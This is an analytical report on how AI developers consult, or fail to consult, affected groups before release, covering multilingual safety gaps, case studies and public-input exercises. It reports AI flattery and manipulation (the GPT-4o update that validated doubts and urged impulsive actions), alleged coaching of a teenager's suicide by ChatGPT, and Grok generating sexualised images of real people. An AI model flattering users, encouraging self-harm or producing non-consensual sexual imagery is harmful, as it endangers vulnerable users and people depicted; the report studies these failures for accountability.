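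Chandran (2026), in *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere*, made a related argument for the news site Rest of World that August. Its most striking example, quoted in the blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, concerns Tigrinya, a language of about 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A test for hate speech or dangerous instructions would miss such mistakes, but a nurse who spoke both languages would notice them at once. The example doesn't show how often the chatbots of 2026 make them.

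Other omissions are harder to spot because the reply is fluent and polite. Linguists who tested AI systems in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish for Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* found that the replies often treated government offices as safe places to seek help. That assumption can be dangerous for someone who has fled one government or fears deportation by another. Banerjee and colleagues also describe models that passed standard toxicity checks even though local reviewers judged their replies insensitive or harmful to one of 11 cultures.

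Even the law differs from country to country. The reviewers of the Cantonese replies for Vij and colleagues worked in Canada, and they found that one copyright prompt, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, no longer tested anything there because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

Local lists of harms are also hard to draw up because somebody has to decide who speaks for the place. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) notes that Chinese researchers identified categories missing from English tests, including political sensitivity. A government may count criticism of itself as a harm, though many of its citizens may disagree. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, want affected communities to help define harm, and warn that governments can use automated moderation for censorship. A developer that asks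 only a ministry will probably get a different list from one that also asks journalists and minority groups.

How much harm these omissions do depends on how people use the models. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) draws on interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries. Where institutions were overstretched, people had begun to use models in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists, so someone who could correct an error was less likely to see it. Yet interviewees in Africa, Asia and South America were generally positive about the models. If a developer withdrew a language because it had done little testing in it, many speakers would lose something they value.

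### Scarce text or absent testers

A developer could reply that more testers would not have helped, because a model behaves badly in Hausa when it is trained on too little Hausa text. The best support for this comes from Lucas and colleagues, who report that reward models, which score replies during post-training, pick the better reply only 49 to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance. They conclude that the problem begins in pre-training and that later adjustments alone can't fix it.

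If they are right, a developer would have to involve Hausa speakers when it chooses its data. The argument weakens the case for adding Hausa speakers to the last round of red-teaming but strengthens the case for consulting them earlier. Reward models also learn from people's ratings, so a shortage of Hausa-speaking raters may partly explain the models' poor accuracy.

A shortage of text can't explain all of these harms. English has more text than any other language, yet Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them which dialect the writer probably used, so their unfamiliarity with the dialect was part of the cause. Vij and colleagues also found somewhat weaker safeguards in Mandarin and Japanese, which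 have plenty of text.

Models now refuse far more harmful requests in Swahili than they did in 2023, though the earlier and later experiments used different models and prompts. The supply of Swahili text has presumably not multiplied in those three years, and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* suggests that additional multilingual safety training explains the improvement. Outside researchers had already publicised the weakness by then, so their objection may have prompted some of that training.

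*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the signal inside models that accompanies a refusal in English. Harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili usually produced less than 10% of it. The paper's explanation is that models represent the harmful ideas but don't connect them to refusal, which would mean the gap is in safety training. Its evidence that models represent the ideas is weaker. Literal translations and culturally adapted versions of a prompt looked alike inside the models, but that could also happen if a model represented neither version well. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that safety tests in such languages often fail to distinguish unsafe behaviour from ungrammatical writing.

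No experiment has kept a model's training data the same and changed only who tested it, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from scarce text and how much from absent testers. Scarce text helps explain why a model makes a mistake in Tigrinya, while the absence of testers helps explain why the mistake is still there at release. A developer that knew about the mistake could have added a warning, sent medical questions to a human translator or delayed the launch in that language, even without more Tigrinya text.

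Outsiders do not reliably fill the gap either. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 safety studies and found that only 18 seriously examined low-resource languages. They searched only for publications in English, so they will have missed some local work, but most developers will miss it too. Institutions from Asia, Africa and Latin America have since formed a network to test AI in local conditions. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that speakers at the launch described a system that had turned "waters have broken", said of a woman going into labour, into "thrown away water".

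### Who is missed, and how well we know it

There is much less evidence about disabled people and children. Reuel and colleagues' seven categories mention neither group, though a test of unequal performance could include both. Some of OpenAI's GPT-4o testers may have been disabled, but the published description doesn't mention disability. Disabled people can also have trouble reporting failures that affect them. A blind person who asks a model to describe a photograph may not be able to tell that the description is wrong.

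Developers do test for child safety, but they have good reasons not to ask children to attack a model, so adult experts have to stand in for them. Outsiders lack the means to check one important part of that work, distinguishing grooming from innocent messages in the same words. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company called Tuteliq, know of no public test that contrasts the two. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from a stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise present, so a filter based only on the words can't tell the difference.

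The table grades the evidence that developers miss each group before release, which is a separate matter from how badly the group is harmed.

| Group | How AI affects them | Evidence that developers miss them | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of less-tested languages | Weaker safeguards, mistranslation, poor advice | Gaps between languages in Vij and colleagues, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri and others | Strong that gaps survive to release; moderate that absent testers are a cause |
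| Speakers of minority dialects and people who mix languages | Ordinary speech flagged as abuse; safeguards that fail | Research that Sabadin and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues review | Moderate; for African American English, researchers traced part of the problem to the labellers |
| Ethnic, religious and sexual minorities | Stereotypes, abuse, wrongful blocking | Two-thirds of release reports silent on bias; raters from different groups flag different material | Moderate |
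| Data workers | Distressing material, poor pay | 92% of release reports silent; no third-party results in Reuel and colleagues | Strong that reports omit them; weak on what companies know privately |
| People whose details are in training data | Exposure of private information | 83% of release reports silent on privacy | Weak; the figure concerns reporting, and the link to consultation is inference |
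| Residents near data centres | Noise, demand for power and water | 59% of release reports silent on environmental cost | Weak; the link to residents is inference |
| Job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants | Decisions they can't see or appeal against | Developers surveyed by Kallina and colleagues seldom involved non-users; Orembo argues that safety tests omit such harms | Moderate for companies in general; weak for the largest developers |
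| Refugees and asylum seekers | Advice that assumes officials are safe to approach | Linguists' tests for Respond Crisis Translation | Weak to moderate; one organisation, though in four languages |
| Disabled people | Tools that fail them in ways other users never meet | No mention in OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o testers or in the categories of Reuel and colleagues | Weak; silence in documents only |
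| Children | Grooming, unsuitable replies | No public tests contrasting grooming with innocent messages, according to Sabadin and colleagues | Weak; developers test for child safety, with adults standing in |

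## Objections that came after release, and objections that were overruled

An objection to an individual release can be traced from the person who raised it to the person who decided what to do about it. This section compares six recent cases, five from OpenAI and one from xAI, by who suffered or objected, whether the developer had asked them or someone in their place, whether anyone gave a warning, what the developer changed, and how long it took.

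Most of these cases are known because something went wrong, which limits what we can conclude from them. Suppose testers at each of two companies raise 100 serious objections in a year. The first company acts on 90 of them before launch and overrules 10, three of which end in scandal. The second acts on 10, overrules 90 and also has three scandals, because most of the harms its testers feared never happen. A newspaper reader would see the same record for both companies, three ignored warnings and no accepted ones. Hindsight also distorts the record, because nobody counts the times a tester felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be harmless. We can therefore learn from these cases that a certain kind of breakdown happens, and sometimes why, but not how often.

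A few decisions to hold something back become public. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. But a developer that quietly retrains a model after a tester's complaint need not announce it.

### ChatGPT and teenagers in distress

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, that over thousands of exchanges it became his "closest confidant", and that it encouraged his most self-destructive thoughts and coached him in planning his death. *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) also reports that OpenAI said it was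 deeply saddened by his death. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones.

OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for much of the period in question, included child-safety specialists, who could speak for children to some extent. But the testers had less than four months with unfinished versions, and the alleged harm built up over many months of conversation with one boy.

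A study published on the day of the lawsuit suggests that adding experts would not have been enough. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, consulted psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, wrote 30 questions about suicide and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions, though ChatGPT and Claude answered some that the researchers considered red flags. The researchers didn't test back-and-forth conversations, so they could not have observed the weakening that OpenAI described. Earlier that month, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had posed as 13-year-olds in conversations with ChatGPT. It typically warned them first, then gave them detailed and dangerous advice when they persisted a little.

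OpenAI could also have learned from a competitor. Character.AI, which people had blamed for more than one teenager's suicide, introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI announced similar controls a week after the Raines sued and released them on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. The timing suggests that the lawsuit caused the change, but it may only have sped it up, because such controls take time to design and OpenAI may already have been working on them.

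ChatGPT's parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as voice and memory. If the system detects signs of self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the company worked with groups including Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It does not mention consulting any teenagers or bereaved families. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) points out that a teenager could still use the basic version without an account. The controls also depend on a parent setting them up, so they help least in families where nobody has noticed a problem.

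On 14 October, seven weeks after the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced an eight-member council to advise it on users' wellbeing. Before the council formally existed, some of its members had helped OpenAI choose which parental controls to build first and had influenced the tone of its alerts to parents. But OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) makes the limits of their role clear: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Arnstein would have put such a body on one of her middle rungs, since its members can give advice but can't require OpenAI to follow it.

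Critics noticed that none of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention, although the death of a suicidal teenager had prompted much of the concern. More than forty experts had asked for such expertise the month before, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025). This is a fair criticism of the council but a weaker one of OpenAI as a whole, which also had a network of more than 90 physicians in 30 countries and worked with some clinicians who specialised in crisis intervention. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that more than 170 mental health experts had helped reduce unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%, by the company's own standard. Still, a clinician asked to improve a reply may have less opportunity than a council member to ask whether the product should offer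 emotional support at all.

OpenAI launched a separate teen version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026, almost a year after the lawsuit. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes its tighter limits on content about self-harm and eating disorders, and its ban on the chatbot suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media called the teen version an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media had advised on the 2025 controls and called them "a good starting point". That didn't stop it from criticising the company later, and OpenAI could hardly present its earlier involvement as approval of what followed.

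### Harm to people who never used the product

Many of the people affected by Grok and Sora 2 had never used either product. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) describes the reaction as "global condemnation".

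There is no public record of xAI consulting likely victims beforehand, but the company had been warned. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video tool would produce topless clips of Taylor Swift on its "spicy" setting even when the request didn't mention nudity. The Consumer Federation of America and other groups then asked regulators to investigate. The failure lay in what xAI did with this information. A more varied pool of testers would probably have added little, because the danger was easy to foresee and other people had already described it in public.

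On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, which made abuse more expensive but didn't forbid it. Over the next few days, Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok, and Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced a block on editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The people in the pictures got a response within about three weeks, largely because governments took up their cause.

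OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes realistic videos with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing them. Living people had to opt in before others could use their faces, but copyright owners had to opt out to keep their characters from appearing. The Wall Street Journal reported the day before launch that OpenAI had begun telling studios and talent agencies about the opt-out rule over the previous week. This counts as informing on Arnstein's ladder, because OpenAI had already set the rule and the studios had almost no time to contest it. OpenAI also allowed videos of dead public figures without their families' agreement.

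Three days after the launch, Altman promised copyright owners a system closer to opt-in. On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. Four days later it issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, after users had managed to imitate Cranston without his consent. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards.

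These objectors had advantages that most people in Grok's pictures lacked, including the women whom strangers had used it to digitally undress. The union could speak for its members, the estate had authority over King's image, and the studios owned material that OpenAI wanted to use. Disney agreed that December to license its characters for Sora and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026, but the objections may not have caused it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) points out that Sora used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. The Disney deal collapsed after the announcement, before any money had been paid.

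### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while but had no test for it in its launch process. The company later acknowledged that the update flattered users, validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

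The evidence for release looked stronger. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to launch because of those users' reactions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The users' approval was misleading because it was probably connected to the fault. One change in the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company had also used ratings, among other measures, to judge whether the new model was an improvement, so a trial with ten times as many users might only have made it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

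OpenAI weighed its testers' unease against the other evidence. But the testers had not identified a specific harm, and "slightly off" is hard to weigh against a favourable user trial. It is also unclear how often testers had felt the same way about updates that caused no trouble. If they often had, launching despite their doubts was more reasonable than it now appears.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout began. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches on testers' judgement even when the numbers looked good. It also proposed an extra trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Written comments could reveal problems that a rating button can't, though people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may be less likely than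 others to object to its purpose.

### The advisers who opposed adult mode

In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced its wellbeing council, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The announcement surprised the company's employees. The Wall Street Journal reported that when OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarise the Journal's report.

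The advisers argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One of them mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and feared that the result would be a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead, so it heard these objections only after making its decision.

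OpenAI's internal figures supported the concern about minors. At one point its age-detection system wrongly classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have made the feature available to about 12 million of them. If even a small fraction had used it, that would have been a very large number of children.

The launch had already slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it again but said adult mode was still coming. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that adult mode still had no launch date.

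By March many others besides the council were objecting. Some employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that this may have been the decisive objection.

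The order of events supports that view, since the council's unanimous opposition in January had not stopped the project. But OpenAI said it delayed the project because it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, which was close to the council's concerns. The advisers may have supplied the argument, and the investors may have given OpenAI a reason to act on it. The accounts rely partly on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't be sure.

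OECD's *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, records the case as a decision to avoid harm before any occurred. Public records of harms that may have been prevented are unusual. Because the launch was halted, nobody can check whether the advisers' prediction was right.

### Blind users and GPT-4 with vision

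The most encouraging case dates back to March 2023, when OpenAI began working with Be My Eyes, an app through which blind people ask sighted volunteers what is in front of their phone's camera. Nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people tested a version in which GPT-4 described the pictures instead. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 with vision, published that September before the model's wider release, reports what they found.

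The testers reported that the model made basic mistakes with great confidence. It told one tester that a menu included a dish that wasn't on it. According to the system card, these errors had become noticeably less frequent and less severe by the end of the pilot. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the road.

The testers influenced a policy as well as the quality of the descriptions. Many wanted to know what people looked like, including their friends and themselves, but OpenAI was wary of letting the model analyse faces because of the risks of bias and loss of privacy. Before most people could use the model, and partly in response to the testers' comments, OpenAI designed a way for the app to describe people's features without naming them.

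Several conditions made this easier than usual. Be My Eyes already knew how to reach blind people, so OpenAI didn't have to find them itself. The pilot lasted about five months, and the testers used the tool in their daily lives rather than in a short session looking for flaws. They also wanted the product to succeed. Most of their requests would make it more useful, whereas accepting the council's objection to adult mode would have meant dropping a product.

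The system card doesn't mention asking the people in the photographs, who also had a stake in the decision. Some might have objected to an app that described their faces to a stranger. OpenAI's refusal to identify people gave them some protection, but OpenAI and Be My Eyes had to guess what these people would accept. The account of the pilot also comes from OpenAI, which had an incentive to report a success.

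### The cases compared

| Case | Who suffered or objected | Whom the developer asked beforehand | Earlier warning | What changed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and teenagers | The Raines and other families, who allege serious harm | Child-safety experts among GPT-4o's testers | Similar accusations against Character.AI | Parental controls, an expert council, a teen version | 34 days from the first of these lawsuits to the controls; almost a year to the teen version |
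| Grok's sexualised images | People in the pictures | No public record of anyone | A journalist and consumer groups, in August 2025 | X blocked the undressing of real people | About three weeks |
| Sora 2 | Studios, performers and families of dead celebrities | Nobody, though it told studios and agencies its rule | Little time for one | More control for owners, stronger limits on likenesses | 3 to 20 days |
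| GPT-4o update | Users | Expert testers and a small group of users | Some testers' sense that it was "slightly off" | Withdrawal of the update, plans for new tests | 4 days |
| Adult mode | Advisers, staff and investors | The expert council, after the announcement | All of the above | Indefinite postponement | About two months after the council objected |
| GPT-4 with vision | Blind testers | Nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people | Testers' reports of errors | Fewer errors, safety warnings, descriptions of faces | During about five months of testing |

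Response time depended more on what the remedy required than on how severe the harm was. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it still had the previous version. A version of ChatGPT for teenagers required new features and a way to identify teenage users. Asking for objections before release therefore matters most for products that have no safer version to go back to.

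A shortage of testers doesn't explain all of these failures. xAI and OpenAI both had some warning before the worst of the trouble with Grok and GPT-4o, and OpenAI's council objected unequivocally to adult mode. In those cases, the developers needed a better way to act on what they already knew. In the Raine case, however, testers may never have had conversations long enough to reveal the problem. If so, under the earlier formula, their chance of noticing it would have been close to zero however many took part.

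### How complaints become tests

Complaints that arrive too late for one model can still improve the next. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it used difficult conversations from real use of its products in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. In the harassment cases, 29% of GPT-5.1's replies broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 18% of GPT-5.5's. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the test concentrates on hard cases.

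Such a test can also show a company that a new model is worse than the previous one. On the standard self-harm cases, the share of unsafe replies rose from 1.3% for GPT-5.4 to 4.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI described most of the declines in performance across its categories as not statistically significant, so this one may have been chance. A parent whose child uses ChatGPT might still want to know which declines were significant.

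OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 using factual errors that users had flagged, as it later did with Astra. GPT-5.5's individual factual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each reply.

Some newer tests also come closer to the kind of failure the Raines allege. OpenAI simulated mental-health conversations with GPT-5.5 and Astra and checked every reply, whereas its standard tests checked only the last one. The company says the new method can reveal problems that emerge over long exchanges, and that models had begun to do too well on the older tests for the results to be informative. It does not cite the lawsuits as a reason, though by then it had spent months defending itself against claims about such conversations.

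A complaint becomes a test only if somebody has the conversation, the conversation enters the sample, and either the user or OpenAI recognises the reply as bad. The users at greatest risk may be the least likely to flag a reply. A person who has become dependent on a chatbot may value the replies that deepen the dependence, and someone with a delusion may be pleased when the chatbot agrees with it. OpenAI can look for such conversations itself, but only if it knows what to look for.

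Affected non-users leave no such data. When Grok edited a photograph to undress a woman, the person who asked for the picture was probably satisfied, and a rating system would have counted the reply as a success, while the woman had no conversation to flag. The same is true of an actor whose face appears in someone else's video and the tenant in the earlier example whose landlord wanted a negative reference. A developer could learn from these people by giving them somewhere to complain and building tests from their reports, as it does for its customers. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents may capture some of the worst cases, but few people would think of a bad reference as an incident.

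### Going to court

People a company did not consult can sometimes sue it. The company can ignore an email, but it may lose by default if it ignores a lawsuit. A lawsuit can also force the company to hand over internal documents, and the publicity may prompt changes long before a judge rules. OpenAI released its parental controls while the Raines' case was at an early stage.

The cases against OpenAI have multiplied since then. In November 2025 it faced seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions, including people with no earlier mental health problems, according to Fortune (2025). By March 2026 at least eight suits alleged that it had contributed to users' deaths, and OpenAI had listed the litigation among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. A family's objection may eventually influence a product decision this way, because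 the risk of losses gives investors a financial reason to care about chatbots' emotional effects.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and other plaintiffs, announced new lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a dozen earlier complaints from the same organisation, many of which the California courts have combined into one coordinated proceeding. In the same week, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data, and eight state attorneys general also sued, as Florida had in June.

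The law affects what form an objection takes. The states mainly allege that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. None of the claims that Bernard and Hendrix describe rests on a duty to consult teenagers or parents before a launch. Because the main allegation concerns what OpenAI told the public, a company could in principle answer much of the complaint by making weaker claims about safety.

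Overruled objections can also resurface in lawsuits. The states cite whistleblowers and internal watchdogs as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. A manager who knows that a tester's warning may be read out in court has a stronger reason to take it seriously. But the manager also has a reason to discourage people from putting warnings in writing, or to avoid asking questions that might produce them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether courts treat a documented objection as a sign of care or as proof of guilt.

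Suing is a poor option for many people whom developers overlook. They need to know that an AI system harmed them, identify the company responsible and find a lawyer, and the law has to recognise the harm. Some parents have months of saved conversations to use as evidence, but a rejected job applicant usually has only a short email saying that the employer chose somebody else.

Most lawsuits also concern harm that has already happened, but on 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued to stop AI companies from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund filed the suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their complaint relies partly on the companies' own warnings that AI could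 destroy humanity.

The nonprofits sued under California's unfair competition law, which allows courts to order a business to stop unlawful practices. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response by the day after filing.

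A private plaintiff can use this law only after losing money or property to the practice in question. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes qualify this way. If the nonprofits' argument succeeds, organisations could object on behalf of people who have never used a model and have not yet been harmed.

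Winning the case itself would be much harder. The nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that developing a model can be unlawful before anyone knows exactly what it will do, which is the problem Collingridge described. They are also objecting in the public's name without a mandate from it. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October have a mandate, because voters in their states elected them and can remove them, but they have asked for much less than a halt to development.

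## What public input and participatory design have changed

Since 2023 several AI companies have run public-input exercises, using surveys, assemblies or series of dialogues to ask outsiders how a model should behave. Participants say what they want from AI in general and seldom look for faults in a product. The company then decides what to do with their answers.

### A constitution written by the public

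Anthropic's 2023 exercise in public input is the best documented. The company shapes its models partly through Constitutional AI, in which a model judges which of two replies better fits a written list of principles, called a constitution, and Anthropic trains it towards the better-fitting replies. Staff had drawn up the original constitution from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to write another.

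A survey firm recruited a sample that resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, though its tools could not match by race. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it also excluded some people who encounter AI only when somebody else uses it on them.

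Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's statements. Each had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution couldn't meet, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275 statements.

The researchers chose among these statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups based on their votes, then calculated each statement's score by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second group that did. The researchers added the highest-scoring statements to the public constitution until it held 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, which put the cutoff at a score of about 0.72.

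*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule over those who disagreed. The score does protect a large minority. If 95% of the bigger group and 70% of the smaller one supported a statement, the score would be only 0.67 and the statement would fail, even though about 86% of all participants supported it. The score does much less for a small minority. If 1% of participants rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the score would be about 0.97 even if all the objectors belonged to the smaller group. Such a minority would also have only ten members in the sample, and since each participant voted on about 38 of the 275 statements, just one or two of the ten would have voted on any given statement.

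*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises the process for offering no formal guarantees and recommends borrowing from the theory of multi-winner elections. Some multi-winner voting rules guarantee places to a group whose members agree, in proportion to the group's size. With 95 places, a group of 1% of the participants could claim roughly one. This would help a small group with a shared demand, though the finished list might contain principles that contradict each other.

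The public constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and presenting all sides, and it described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour. It also covered making replies accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, for which Anthropic's list had no specific principle. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

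| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as a rating from head-to-head comparisons | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, on the same kind of scale | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

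Bias fell by a comparatively large amount for disability, which fits the new principle. The harmlessness result favoured Anthropic's version and was barely statistically significant, but a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer its replies only about 53% of the time. The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum than those of Anthropic's model, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. However, it explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while Anthropic's model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

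The public's model was an experiment, and much less of the public's input reached Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published in March 2024, reports one addition to Claude's constitution, a principle on understanding and being accessible to people with disabilities, which the company credits with reducing stereotypes. If about half of the public's 95 ideas were new to Anthropic, it adopted one out of nearly fifty. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, use this as an example of how little influence consultation gives people. Participants had read that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, which it did, but some may reasonably have expected to be able to use that chatbot. Anthropic's account doesn't explain why the company left out the other new ideas.

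The one adopted principle is still a success, because it came from a cross-section of the public and concerned a group that Anthropic had overlooked in its own list. It gave the company a direction to work in, but the company couldn't learn from it which replies were failing disabled people, or how.

### OpenAI's surveys and Meta's forums

OpenAI began by giving grants for experiments in collective decision-making and running a pilot, with the Collective Intelligence Project, that asked the American public to rank the risks of AI. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the ranking would inform the company's evaluations and release criteria. The pilot was more closely tied to decisions made before release than most later exercises were.

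By February 2025 OpenAI had begun seeking public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that August, a survey of about 1,000 people, a third of them in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each saw between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each and gave reasons.

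OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate the public's approval of the Spec, because the model had already been trained on human preference data and could have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the document. The disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

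OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, using both software and a researcher who read the answers. The researcher noticed, as the software had not, that participants wanted the model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation. Internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. The company never asked the participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant.

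LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists the main outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It refused a popular request for more tailored political content because that could be used to target individuals on a mass scale, and it deferred another request to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI gave reasons for its decisions, so these participants were heard as well as consulted, and their input modestly changed the document. OpenAI had warned that proposals to change more fundamental rules were less likely to succeed.

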